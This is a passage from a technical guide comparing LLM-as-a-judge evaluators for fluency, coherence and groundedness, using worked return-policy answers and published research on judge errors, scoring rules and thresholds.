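| Facts that contradict the source | 2.80 | 2.91 |

GPT-3.5's coherence scores barely changed in response to the two types of error that targeted coherence. Spelling mistakes, which leave the order of ideas intact, lowered coherence scores almost eight times as much as shuffled sentences did. Contradictions of the source lowered fluency scores more than wrong verb forms did, although a sentence can contradict its source and still be fluent.

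The small effect of shuffling may be partly due to the texts. The example summary that Hu and colleagues print has only three sentences, and a reader can follow it in almost any order. But this doesn't explain why spelling affected coherence scores or why contradictions affected fluency scores.

GPT-4 detected more of the relevant errors than GPT-3.5 but was worse at ignoring irrelevant ones. Prometheus, a smaller model trained for evaluation, did worst at both. Instructions to consider only the stated criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. Longer definitions changed GPT-3.5's behaviour very little, and the confusion remained even when the researchers left the criterion blank. They suspect that the judge relies mainly on the name of a criterion. If so, a judge might ignore Microsoft's requirement for complex sentences and give A a 5 because it sounds fluent. Microsoft's sample results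 suggest otherwise, so developers should test this with their own judge.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides more recent evidence that judges can neglect the rubric. The researchers took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, and reversed the meaning of each criterion while keeping the answer the same. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped for only 16.8% of the answers written by one model, Gemma, and 32.2% of those by another, LLaMA. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked only some of them by hand. Badly reversed criteria may therefore explain some of the failures to flip, though they seem unlikely to explain most of them.

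The evidence on fluency and coherence is more mixed. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a review of research on judge models, still lists confusing fluency with relevance among their common faults. But Haldar and colleagues found that newer judges separate the criteria fairly well. They had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with about 27 billion parameters, score the 1,600 summaries in *SummEval* on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, using a separate prompt for each criterion.

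They used Krippendorff's alpha to test whether scores on different criteria moved together. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for systematic disagreement. Averaged over all pairs of criteria, it was 0.10 for Gemma, 0.06 for Qwen, 0.05 for the human experts and 0.45 for the crowd workers, who rated everything much alike.

But Gemma's coherence and fluency scores agreed at 0.53, compared with −0.17 for the experts' scores. A developer who uses Gemma for both tests may therefore be measuring much the same thing twice.

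Microsoft's fluency and coherence prompts avoid some of the confusion by leaving out the context, so the judge can't mark an answer down for contradicting it. Each evaluator also makes its own call to the judge, which seems to help. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, studied the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences every sub-score. When six inexpensive judges scored each quality of a Portuguese essay in a separate call, the median correlation attributed to halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that judges show more halo than trained human raters, so people who score several qualities at once need the same precaution.

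### Scores near the top, and false answers with full marks

Most current models write grammatical English and put their sentences in a sensible order, so tests of fluency and coherence reveal few faults. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) had six models write customer-support dialogues and GPT-5-mini judge them. In English, the models' average coherence scores ranged from 2.98 to 3.00 out of 3, which hardly distinguished Claude Sonnet 4 from Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model.

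Fluency scores were already clustered before chat assistants became common. The experts' median rating was 5 for 86% of the *SummEval* summaries, which date from 2020 or earlier, so giving every summary a 5 would have matched the experts that often. Gemma matched them 13% of the time and Qwen 25%, and when the models differed from the experts, they usually scored lower. Their agreement with the experts was negative, at −0.38 for Gemma and −0.19 for Qwen.

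Those figures understate the judges' performance. The summaries are entirely in lower case, and the prompt told the judges to check for capitalization problems. The experts gave high scores anyway, so the judges may have followed the written instructions more literally than the experts did. The judges' scores also had a modest positive rank correlation with the experts' scores (0.25 and 0.30), so they separated better summaries from worse ones to some extent, even though they were often too low.

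Haldar and colleagues then trained simple statistical models to predict the experts' ratings from the judges' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. On 320 summaries held out from training, the predictions agreed with the experts at about 0.56 for Gemma and 0.60 for Qwen. The judges' activations therefore contained information about fluency that was missing from their scores. Part of the gain comes from learning how generously the experts used the scale, but retraining on the judges' scores alone didn't close the gap.

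When scores are bunched together, a rare failure also barely changes the average. Suppose 95 of 100 answers score 5 and the other five score 4, for an average of 4.95. If an update garbles an answer that scored 5 and its score falls to 1, the average only falls to 4.91. The number of answers below the threshold is more informative, and the developer can check those answers to find the one that broke.

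Reliability may also be lower when nearly all answers are equally coherent, because much of the remaining variation in scores is noise. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports reliability of 0.40 to 0.68 for coherence on HelpSteer-2, a set of rated assistant answers, compared with 0.66 to 0.89 for helpfulness and complexity. Reliability was high for every criterion on the *SummEval* summaries, which vary more in coherence than in fluency.

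Neither test measures whether a response is true. A newer version of Microsoft's *General purpose evaluators* describes both as measures of writing quality "independent of factual correctness". Neither judge receives the shop's return policy, so B should get the same scores as A.

Under Microsoft's fluency rubric, a false answer can score higher than a true one. If the ornate version of the return policy said "60 days" instead of "30 days", it should get a 4 or 5 for fluency, while A gets a 3. At a pass mark of 4, the false answer would pass and the true one would fail. Both judges would be working correctly, since a wrong number is not a fault in the language or the order of ideas.

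### Where the tests are worth running

These tests are most useful when the language itself is likely to be faulty, such as when output stops partway because the model has reached its token limit. A fluency judge should give a lower score to an obvious fragment like "Items can be returned within 30 days with the original". But it may miss a cut that falls between sentences. When Hu and colleagues deleted a sentence from each text, the fluency score from GPT-3.5 fell by only 0.05 and the coherence score by 0.09. Many model services report whether an answer reached the token limit, and checking that is more reliable and takes less compute.

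If an English-speaking customer gets a reply in flawless Spanish, the fluency judge could give it full marks because it doesn't receive the customer's question. The coherence judge does receive the question, so it is more likely to detect the wrong language, but an ordinary language detector is enough when the whole answer is in the wrong language. A fluency test is more useful when the model switches language halfway through a sentence, or when stray symbols and pieces of the prompt end up in the answer.

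The evaluators are more useful for testing small and experimental models. In *ELF* (2026), a paper on a new type of language model, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 500 texts from each of several experimental systems. The best system averaged 3.43 out of 5 for fluency and only 2.05 for coherence. At that level, the two scores clearly measure different things, because the sentences are passable but don't form a coherent text. A developer who replaces a large model with a small one to save money has a similar reason to run both tests.

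The same is true of languages with little training data. In the Estonian dialogues that Chung and Freienthal studied, GPT-4.1 mini averaged 2.35 out of 3 for fluency and Llama 3.1 8B only 1.06. Native speakers who read 100 of the dialogues generally found them logical but unnatural. They complained about phrases that seemed translated from English and about an overly formal tone, which Microsoft's rubric might well reward.

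Judges can also be less reliable in these languages. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) asked a small Qwen model to choose between good answers and versions that had been deliberately damaged, for example by removing or shuffling sentences. The model chose the good answer 81.5% of the time in English but 66% in Swahili, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment used only ten original answers per language, so the exact gap is uncertain.

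Chung and Freienthal conclude that fluency rankings carry over between Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian but coherence rankings don't. They report a rank correlation for coherence of −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian. This is hard to reconcile with their own average scores, which put the six models in almost the same order in both languages. They recommend having experts rate about 100 examples and comparing those ratings with the judge's scores before relying on it in a new language, which is advice that doesn't depend on the coherence result.

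According to Microsoft's documentation, its fluency and coherence evaluators support only English responses, so this check is essential for other languages. Microsoft also warns that scores may be less reliable for responses under about 20 tokens. Answer A is probably that short, as are many good answers to simple customer questions.

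## Groundedness

A groundedness evaluator receives the shop's return policy along with the answer, so it can catch the wrong deadline in answer B, which the relevance, fluency and coherence evaluators miss. Answer C is harder to score because its last sentence offers free return postage, and the policy doesn't mention postage. Some evaluators pass a claim only if the context supports it, and others pass any claim the context doesn't contradict. C can therefore score 0.75 in one library and 1.00 in another, even if neither judge model makes a mistake.

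### Support, contradiction, truth and completeness

Someone who checks an answer against a source could be asking any of four questions:

- Does the context support each claim?
- Is each claim free of contradiction with the context?
- Is each claim true?
- Does the answer include everything important?

Groundedness in the strict sense is only about whether the source supports the answer. It is easy to confuse with the other three because all four usually give the same result. For example, if the shop's policy page is accurate, answer A does well on all of them.

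To show how they differ, suppose that the shop has just cut its deadline to 14 days without updating the policy page, and that it charges for return postage.

| Claim | Supported | Not contradicted | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You can return items within 30 days." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "You can return items only within 14 days." | No | No | Yes |
| "Return postage is free." | No | Yes | No |

The 30-day claim would mislead a customer, although the assistant reported its source correctly. The 14-day claim is true, but it contradicts the only source the assistant had. Nothing supports the postage claim, but the policy does not mention postage and so does not contradict it.

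A claim can be both supported and contradicted only if the context is inconsistent. This can happen in a RAG system, for example when it retrieves the old and new versions of the same policy page. If one version supports "30 days" and the other contradicts it, the judge has to label the claim as either supported or contradicted.

Completeness is a property of the whole answer. "You have 30 days" is fully supported by the context but incomplete. An answer that repeats the entire policy and then adds "You don't need a receipt" is complete, but the context contradicts its last claim.

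None of the evaluators described below can establish truth, so A gets full marks even if the policy page is out of date.

### Ragas and promptfoo count supported claims

In Ragas' *Faithfulness*, a claim passes only if the judge can infer it from the context:

faithfulness = claims the context supports ÷ all claims

In one worked example of groundedness scoring, the context describes Albert Einstein as a German-born physicist, born on 14 March 1879. The answer says he was born in Germany on 20 March 1879. The judge can infer the country from "German-born", so that claim passes, but the date contradicts the context and fails. One of the two claims is supported, so the score is 0.5.

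That date contradicts the context, so the example doesn't show how the rule treats a claim the context doesn't address. Promptfoo's *Context faithfulness*, which uses the same formula, has an example that does. The context is "Paris is the capital of France", and the answer adds that Paris has 2.2 million residents. The population figure is roughly right for the city proper, but the context doesn't contain it, so the answer scores 0.5.

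Under this rule, a contradicted claim, such as B's wrong deadline, counts the same as an unsupported one, such as C's invented benefit. C (0.75) scores higher than B (0.67) only because it contains four claims instead of three.

Ragas also lets developers replace the judge in the checking step with HHEM-2.1-Open, a small, free classifier from Vectara. The formula stays the same.

The groundedness rule is strict, and some parts of a good answer have no source that could support them. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested assistants on three-part questions when the reference material covered only some of the parts. A student might ask whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score a course requires and whether a 70% average is enough. If the material doesn't cover the average, the assistant should answer the first two parts and say that it can't answer the third.

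Mohammadi labelled 20 of the responses by hand and found five with no unsupported claims. Ragas scored all 20 below 1 because it counted advice, arithmetic on figures from the context and "I don't have that information" as unsupported. If any score below 1 counts as a detected problem, the Ragas results matched Mohammadi's labels on 15 of the 20 responses, the same as an evaluator that failed every response. A lower threshold didn't separate the good responses from the bad ones either.

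The sample is small and had only one labeller, and Mohammadi doesn't regard the result as a flaw in Ragas, which measures whether a response stays within its context. But many customer-service answers contain sentences of this kind. Suppose the shop's assistant correctly tells a customer who bought a lamp on 1 May that the deadline is 31 May. The date follows from the policy, but a judge could mark it as unsupported because the policy contains no dates.

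Support is also hard to classify when an answer makes a slightly stronger claim than its source. In Mohammadi's tests, "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5", and "many job sites prohibit bots" became an unqualified "no". Mohammadi counts a dropped qualifier as an added claim. A judge that can return only "supported" or "unsupported" cannot record that most of the sentence was right.

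These cases matter more once the obvious fabrications are gone. When Mohammadi added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material, the share of uncovered parts with an unsupported claim fell from 71% to 0 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 90% to 6% for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the remaining errors were strengthened claims, though the count depended heavily on the judge.

### DeepEval counts claims without a contradiction

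The formula in DeepEval's *Faithfulness* is the same, except that it counts "truthful" claims. A claim is "truthful" if it "does not contradict any facts presented in the retrieval_context" (DeepEval's name for the context), whether or not it is actually true. A claim that the context doesn't address therefore counts as truthful.

The FAQ on the same documentation page gives a different rule, under which "a real-world truth absent from the retrieved text still counts as unfaithful". Confident AI, the company behind DeepEval, also describes the metric on its commercial platform as a count of claims that the context supports. C scores 1.00 under the rule in the main text and 0.75 under the rule in the FAQ.

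DeepEval's settings suggest that it applies the lenient rule. Its penalize_ambiguous_claims option, which stops ambiguous claims from counting as faithful, is off by default.

Accounts from people who have used or rebuilt the evaluator agree. The developer eyanpen, in *Known Pitfall in DeepEval Faithfulness Metric*, describes four steps. A language model extracts facts from the context, then extracts claims from the answer, and then gives each claim a verdict of "yes" (consistent with the context), "no" (contradicted) or "idk" (the context has no relevant information). The last step calculates the score:

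default score = (all claims − "no" verdicts) ÷ all claims

score with penalize_ambiguous_claims = (all claims − "no" verdicts − "idk" verdicts) ÷ all claims

With the option on, the result matches Ragas' rule, provided that both tools extract the same claims and reach the same verdicts.

eyanpen came across the default rule while testing a system that answers questions about mobile-network standards. Asked how a 5G network sets up a data session, the system gave a detailed technical answer. The search step had fetched only entries from tables of contents, such as a note that a document has a section called "Session Management". The judge gave all 20 claims in the answer an "idk", and the score was (20 − 0) ÷ 20 = 1.00. The accompanying explanation stated that the answer "fully aligns with the retrieval context". With the option on, the same verdicts would give 0.

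This is one user's report of a single case, but a public code review contains a very similar one. In *Add faithfulness metric*, the developer chaecramb (2025) rewrote the evaluator in another programming language for GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chat assistant, and followed DeepEval in treating "idk" as faithful. In a trial run, the assistant explained how to apply for a passport. The evaluator had received no context, so it had no facts to compare with the ten claims it extracted from the answer. It judged every claim "idk" and gave the answer a score of 1.

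A colleague later traced the problem to a line of code that looked for the sources in a database before anyone had saved them there. An answer about starting a business scored 1.0 both with the faulty line and after the line was corrected and the sources were present. Only the written explanation changed, so a test that checked only the score would have missed the fault.

*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) reports the same effect on a larger scale. GPT-4o mini answered 250 biomedical questions using documents from each of five search methods, and once without documents. DeepEval's average faithfulness score was between 0.893 and 0.902 with documents and 0.978 without them. Removing the evidence raised the score because it left nothing for the answers to contradict. DeepEval's relevance score, however, fell from at least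 0.658 with documents to 0.287 without them.

Refusals may explain some of the 0.978. The model was instructed to report insufficient evidence when the documents didn't contain an answer, and a plain refusal contains little that any context could contradict. The default rule also counts unsupported claims as faithful, so a high score is weak evidence that an answer is based on its sources. Bal and Puhan call faithfulness without a context meaningless, but they also take the scores of about 0.9 as a sign that their prompt suppresses hallucination, which the default rule can't show.

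The strict_mode setting changes any imperfect score to 0, but C still scores 1 because its score under the default rule is perfect. C scores 0 only if the developer turns on both options. Another setting, truths_extraction_limit, caps the number of facts the evaluator takes from the context. In a long returns policy, a low cap could leave out the deadline, and then no extracted fact would contradict B's 60 days.

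DeepEval has added two modes that use Jev, the separate judging model that can also score relevance. In hybrid mode, a language model extracts the claims and Jev answers a yes-or-no question about each one. DeepEval labels a claim truthful if the probability of "yes" is above 0.65, contradictory if it is below 0.35, and borderline otherwise.

When Jev works alone, it judges whether the context supports every claim, whether the answer is free of contradictions, and how much of the answer is grounded. The score is the average of these three judgements, with the first counted twice. Switching to this mode therefore changes the metric from a test of contradiction to one that depends mainly on support, although its name stays the same.

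### Microsoft's two rubrics

The groundedness evaluator in Microsoft's .NET library contains two rubrics and chooses between them automatically. If the conversation the developer passes in includes a user message, the evaluator treats that message as the question and uses the rubric in the right-hand column. Otherwise, it uses the one in the middle column.

| Score | Without a question | With a question |
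|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unrelated to the context | Unrelated to the question or the context |
| 2 | Contradicts or misrepresents the context | On a related topic but doesn't answer the question |
| 3 | Accurate, but adds unsupported details | Tries to answer but includes incorrect information |
| 4 | Omits essential details | Correct but incomplete |
| 5 | Fully grounded and complete | Fully correct and complete |

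In the rubric without a question, one example at level 3 is an accurate description of a new smartphone with an added claim that the phone "comes with a free case". C's invented offer of free postage is the same kind of error, so C should get a 3. B contradicts the policy and should get a 2.

The rubric used with a question has no level for a complete, correct answer with an invented addition. Level 3 is for "incorrect information not supported by the context", but the context neither supports nor contradicts C's claim about postage. Level 4 is for incomplete answers, and C leaves nothing out. Level 5 rules out "extraneous information", but a customer who asks about returns might well want to know about postage. A judge that focuses on the missing support would choose 3, while one that focuses on the correct and complete first sentence could reasonably choose 5.

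Including the customer's message also changes B's score. Both examples at level 3 of this rubric contradict their context. In one, the recipe requires two eggs and the answer recommends three. B makes the same kind of mistake and should get a 3, one point more than it gets without the message. At a pass mark of 3, B passes only if the developer includes the message.

Most developers will probably include the query, because the relevance and coherence evaluators need it. They then get the rubric that doesn't account for unsupported additions, perhaps without knowing that the other rubric exists.

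Both rubrics also combine groundedness with completeness, and the one with a question adds relevance. Ragas gives "You have 30 days" full marks because its only claim is supported, but Microsoft's judge should give it a 4 because it leaves out the receipt. Under the rubric without a question, "You have 30 days, and return postage is free" fits level 4 for its omission and level 3 for its unsupported addition. The prompt has no rule for combining these faults, so the score depends on which one the judge gives more weight.

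Much less is public about Groundedness Pro, the hosted evaluator. Microsoft's code sends the question, answer and context to the service and receives a score. The code contains no rubric, so a developer can't use it to work out how the service would score free postage. According to the code's comments, the evaluator ignores images and considers only the last turn of a conversation. A developer can learn how it treats C only by submitting C and a range of similar answers.

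### The four answers under each rule

The table assumes that every verdict is correct, that A and B each contain three claims and C contains four, and that the policy covers nothing in D (the opening hours). For Jev, it also assumes that support and contradiction are each judged as exactly 0 or 1, and that the grounded portion equals the share of supported claims.

| Rule | A (correct) | B (60 days) | C (free postage) | D (opening hours) |
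|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas, promptfoo | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0 |
| DeepEval, default | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepEval, penalize_ambiguous_claims on | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0 |
| DeepEval, Jev alone | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Microsoft, without the question | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Microsoft, with the question | 5 | 3 | 3 to 5 | 1 or 2 |

Every rule gives A a perfect score and B a lower one. The rules differ on C and D, which go beyond the policy without contradicting it. DeepEval's default rule gives D a perfect score because a return policy can't contradict a statement about opening hours. DeepEval's relevance evaluator would mark down D but not C, so C could get perfect scores on both tests.

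The two libraries also rank the answers differently. Ragas ranks the answer with the opening hours last, while DeepEval's default ranks the one with the wrong deadline last. A team that switched from one library to the other could see its assistant's faithfulness score improve without changing the assistant.

*Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (2026) describes evaluators that give a claim 1 point for "yes", 0.5 for "unsure" and 0 for "no". If the judge marks the postage claim as unsure, C scores 3.5 ÷ 4, or about 0.88, and eyanpen's 20 unverifiable claims would score 0.5. But a judge can be quite certain that a policy doesn't mention postage, so whether such a claim gets half a point or none depends on how the prompt defines "unsure".

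### Scoring completeness separately

A claim-based score doesn't measure omissions, because it covers only the claims in the answer. An assistant could even raise its score by writing less. If C kept only the deadline, its score under Ragas' rule would rise from 0.75 to 1.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) argue in *All claims are equal, but some claims are more equal than others* that existing factuality measures are insensitive to missing or false key information because they give all claims the same weight.

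The LiveRAG competition scored omissions separately from faithfulness. According to the *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025), its judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, extracted claims from a reference answer and classified each by its usefulness. The coverage score measured how much of the vital information the system's answer included. The faithfulness score, based on the one in Ragas, measured whether the retrieved passages supported the answer.

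If A is the reference answer and its three facts have equal weight, "You have 30 days" would get 1 for faithfulness but only 0.33 for coverage. C would get 0.75 for faithfulness and 1 for coverage. From these two scores, the developer can tell whether to look for something missing or something invented, whereas Microsoft's single score could be 4 for both answers. However, a coverage score requires reference answers.

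### Choosing a rule

DeepEval's default has the advantage of tolerating harmless sentences. A rule that requires support from the context can fail a customer service assistant for offering more help, explaining a common term or working out a date. It can also penalize a reasonable summary. In another of eyanpen's examples, the context described each step of a network procedure, and the answer concluded that several parts of the network cooperate closely. The judge returned "idk" because the context never stated this directly, so the answer scores lower with penalize_ambiguous_claims on.

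A rule that passes every claim the context neither supports nor contradicts can't distinguish a polite offer of help from an invented benefit such as free postage. For an assistant that states prices, deadlines or legal conditions, an invented benefit is likely to do more harm than a false alarm, so requiring the context to support each claim is the better default. The developer can reduce false alarms by having the judge ignore greetings, offers of help and simple arithmetic. DeepEval allows this through a custom prompt template, although changing the template also changes what the score means.

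An assistant that rightly says it lacks information could get the lowest groundedness score in one suite and the highest in another. Suppose the customer asks who pays for return postage, and the assistant replies, "I don't have that information." Mohammadi's results suggest that Ragas may count this reply as unsupported. DeepEval's default should pass it, since nothing in the policy contradicts it. Microsoft's rubric for evaluations that include a question could place it at level 2, because the reply stays on topic without answering.

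The developer also has to decide which texts count as the context. LiveRAG's faithfulness score considered only the first ten passages a system submitted, so a claim supported only by the eleventh would have counted as unsupported. Strands Agents' faithfulness evaluator checks an answer against the conversation history. If a customer writes, "A friend told me return postage is free", and the assistant agrees, a judge might find support for the claim in the customer's message.

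## Why fabricated but plausible claims pass

Some fabricated claims pass because the scoring rule allows them, which can happen with DeepEval's default rule and one of Microsoft's rubrics. If the rule requires claims to be supported, as Ragas' does, the free postage in answer C should always lower the score.

An evaluator can pass a fabricated claim because its judge mistakes a plausible claim for a supported one. The evaluator may also omit the claim when splitting the answer, or mark it unsupported but still produce an average score above the threshold. If the context itself is wrong, even a perfect judge will pass a false claim that matches it.

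### Missing support is harder to spot than contradiction

The judge only has to find the sentence in the policy that gives a different deadline to reject answer B. To reject the postage claim in C, it has to establish that no sentence in the policy covers return postage, which is easy when the policy is one sentence long but much harder when the context is a court decision.

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, measured the difference with PARCEL, a benchmark using 85 decisions by New York's highest court. Lawyers often follow a citation with a short note in parentheses about what the court held. The researchers had a language model write such notes from the decisions and then distort them. To create a contradiction, the model might reverse the outcome or credit the majority's view to a dissenting judge. To create an absent claim, it might add a precedent the court never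 cited, an argument the court never discussed or a plausible procedural detail, such as the date of a motion.

The benchmark contains 3,396 claims. The decisions support about a quarter of them, contradict half and don't address the rest. Seven judge models read the full decision with one claim at a time and labelled the claim as supported, refuted or not found. Overall, they labelled 15.4% of the claims that the decisions don't address as supported, but only 4.3% of the contradicted ones.

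| Judge model | Contradicted claims accepted | Absent claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.37% | 3.67% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2.41% | 8.25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.18% | 9.55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.14% | 11.66% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.95% | 12.60% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.73% | 13.43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.42% | 48.76% |

Llama was about average at recognizing contradictions but accepted almost half of the absent claims. A developer who tested it only on answers like B would not have known that it would miss answers like C.

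Invented precedents were the hardest absent claims to label. The models labelled 72% of them correctly on average, compared with about 80% for the other two kinds, and Llama labelled only 24% correctly. These figures count the label "refuted" as a mistake, although a claim with that label would also fail a groundedness test.

Gemini 3 Flash may lead partly because the researchers also used it to collect the real lawyers' notes that served as examples for the synthetic claims. Even so, the gap between the best and worst models is large enough that using a stronger judge is the obvious first remedy.

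A stronger judge costs more to run and can raise more false alarms. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an evaluator that labels each claim as supported, contradicted or absent. They ran it with GPT-4o mini as the judge and then with GLM-4.7, a stronger and more expensive model. Precision here is the share of failed answers that contain an error, and recall is the share of faulty answers that the evaluator fails.

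| Test set | Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 answers | GPT-4o mini | 0.845 | 0.718 |
| 408 answers | GLM-4.7 | 0.808 | 0.983 |
| 2,675 answers | GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.920 |
| 2,675 answers | GLM-4.7 | 0.663 | 0.992 |

With GLM-4.7, the evaluator missed almost no bad answers, but on the larger set, a third of the answers it rejected were ones people had labeled good. Some of those may contain errors that people overlooked. When reviewers rechecked the 408 answers in the smaller set, they raised the number of marked error passages from 86 to 865.

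Another remedy is to use several judges. All seven models were wrong on only eight of the 3,396 PARCEL claims, and Demir and Canbaz suggest that a majority vote could substantially reduce the risk. Their counts make this look doubtful for these seven models. At least four were wrong on 158 claims (4.65%), so a majority vote could be wrong that often, while Gemini 3 Flash alone was wrong on about 3%.

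A stricter panel that rejected a claim if any judge rejected it would let through at most eight unsupported claims. But it would also wrongly reject any supported claim that a single judge rejected, and Llama alone rejected about 11% of the supported claims. Either kind of panel needs seven calls for each claim instead of one.

### Judges draw on their own knowledge

Some of the claims that most of the models got wrong were true. One decision upheld a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law. The claim described the case as "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", which is what that section covers, but those words don't appear in the decision. The models frequently accepted the claim. Demir and Canbaz count this as an error because a model that accepts it must have relied on its training to know what the section covers.

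The same tendency can let a fabricated claim pass. A judge trained on many return policies was probably trained on many offers of free return postage, so it may accept C's last sentence because it resembles them.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested what judges do when a reference answer conflicts with their knowledge. They gave 13 judge models a question, a reference answer and a new answer, and asked whether the new answer was correct according to the reference. They then replaced the reference with a false one. For a question whose true reference was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, a plausible swap used Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, and a random swap used someone unconnected with football. A judge that follows its instructions should accept whichever name the reference gives.

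Many judges didn't. The table shows their accuracy with random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions. Each judge graded equal numbers of matching and non-matching answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Judge model | True reference | Swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
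| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |

The drop seems to come from the conflict between the false reference and the judge's own answer. When the researchers used a judge's own wrong answer as the false reference, accuracy hardly changed. The drop was larger when the swapped-in name was famous, and smaller for questions about facts that change quickly. This is mildly reassuring for the shop, since a judge is unlikely to have a firm answer of its own about one retailer's deadline. The risk is greater for an assistant that answers questions about medicine or consumer law.

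This evidence bears on groundedness only indirectly, because the experiment used short reference answers instead of retrieved documents. Most of the errors were also false alarms, in which judges rejected an answer that matched the false reference. But Llama, which scored 36.2%, made the opposite error too. Even if it rejected every matching answer, it must have accepted at least 28% of the answers that didn't match. The same model accepted almost half of the absent claims in PARCEL.

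Changing the prompt helped only a little. Under the standard prompt, GPT-4o lost 48.7 percentage points on SciQ with random swaps. More forceful instructions reduced the loss to 34.1 points, but asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2. With plausible swaps, step-by-step reasoning helped slightly. Changing the model helped far more, as the results for GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 show. Reasoning models write much more before they answer, so each verdict takes longer and costs more.

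A judge that sticks strictly to the text will also reject some fair summaries. For example, a strict groundedness test would fail a summary that replaces the section number of a New York traffic law with "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident." A good legal assistant should offer that translation because it is clearer to readers who don't know the laws by number.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, used human labels that separate "benign" additions from real errors. Annotators called an addition benign if it was missing from the source article but supported by general knowledge. The researchers' own evaluator, FaithJudge, failed 34 of the 84 summaries in this category and passed the other 50. A developer who wants consistent treatment has to decide whether common knowledge counts as support and write that decision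 into the judge's prompt.

### Averages hide single errors

Even with perfect verdicts, a fabricated claim can pass because the evaluator averages over the whole answer. Suppose that an answer contains n claims, k of them fabricated, and that the threshold is t. The answer passes if

(n − k) ÷ n ≥ t, which is the same as k ≤ n × (1 − t)

With 20 claims and a threshold of 0.7, up to 20 × 0.3 = 6 fabricated claims can pass. The table gives the maximum for other combinations.

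| Claims in the answer | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 6 | 2 |

At a threshold of 0.7, B fails with 0.67 and C passes with 0.75. Raising the threshold to 0.9 catches C, but only while the answer is short. If the shop had a longer policy and the assistant added six accurate details from it, nine of C's ten claims would be supported and it would pass with 0.9, even though the customer would still expect free postage.

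Mistakes by the judge make this worse. An answer with 7 fabricated claims out of 20 should score 0.65 and fail, but if the judge accepts one of them, the score rises to 0.7 and the answer passes. If the judge accepts each fabricated claim with a probability of 15.4%, the average rate for absent claims in PARCEL, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.846⁷, or about 69%.

Real answers often contain a few bad claims among many good ones, which an average hides. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, analysed eight systems that answer legal questions from retrieved texts. One of the best, which combined keyword search with GPT-5, wrote about 18 claims per answer on European data protection law. On average, only 1.5% of the claims in an answer were bad, but 20.1% of the answers contained at least one bad claim.

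Of the 30 faulty answers, 15 contained a single bad claim and none contained more than five. An answer with 18 claims, five of them bad, scores 0.72. A test with a threshold of 0.7 could therefore have passed nearly all of the faulty answers, depending on their length.

The exact rates may be unreliable. For several systems, the reported share of answers with a contradicted claim is higher than the share with any bad claim, which should be impossible under Das and colleagues' definitions.

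The simplest remedy is to fail an answer if any claim lacks support, as the evaluator from Yu and colleagues does. Setting the threshold to 1 in Ragas has the same effect. But the more claims an answer contains, the more likely the judge is to wrongly reject at least one. The PARCEL judges wrongly rejected 2.2% of supported claims. At that rate, if the errors are independent, a fully supported answer with three claims fails about 6% of the time, and one with 20 claims fails 36% of the time (1 − 0.978²⁰).

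The rule is therefore practical for short answers, but for long ones only if the judge is very reliable. A compromise is to allow no unsupported claims about prices, deadlines or legal conditions and to average the scores for all other claims. The developer then has to write and maintain the list of claims that matter.

### Evaluators can lose or merge claims

A claim-based evaluator checks only the claims it extracts. If the splitter omits "Return postage is free" from its list for C, the remaining three claims are all supported and C scores 1.

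Merging claims can have the same effect. If the splitter produces "Items can be returned within 30 days and return postage is free" and the source supports only half of it, the judge must still give a single verdict. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports a recurring fault in which a model accepted statements with several parts on partial evidence.

Dropped claims seem to be rare. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. They found one claim that misstated the answer and three missing claims. The missing claims equal less than 1% of the number extracted, but the answers averaged 27 claims each, so as many as three of the 15 answers may be missing a claim.

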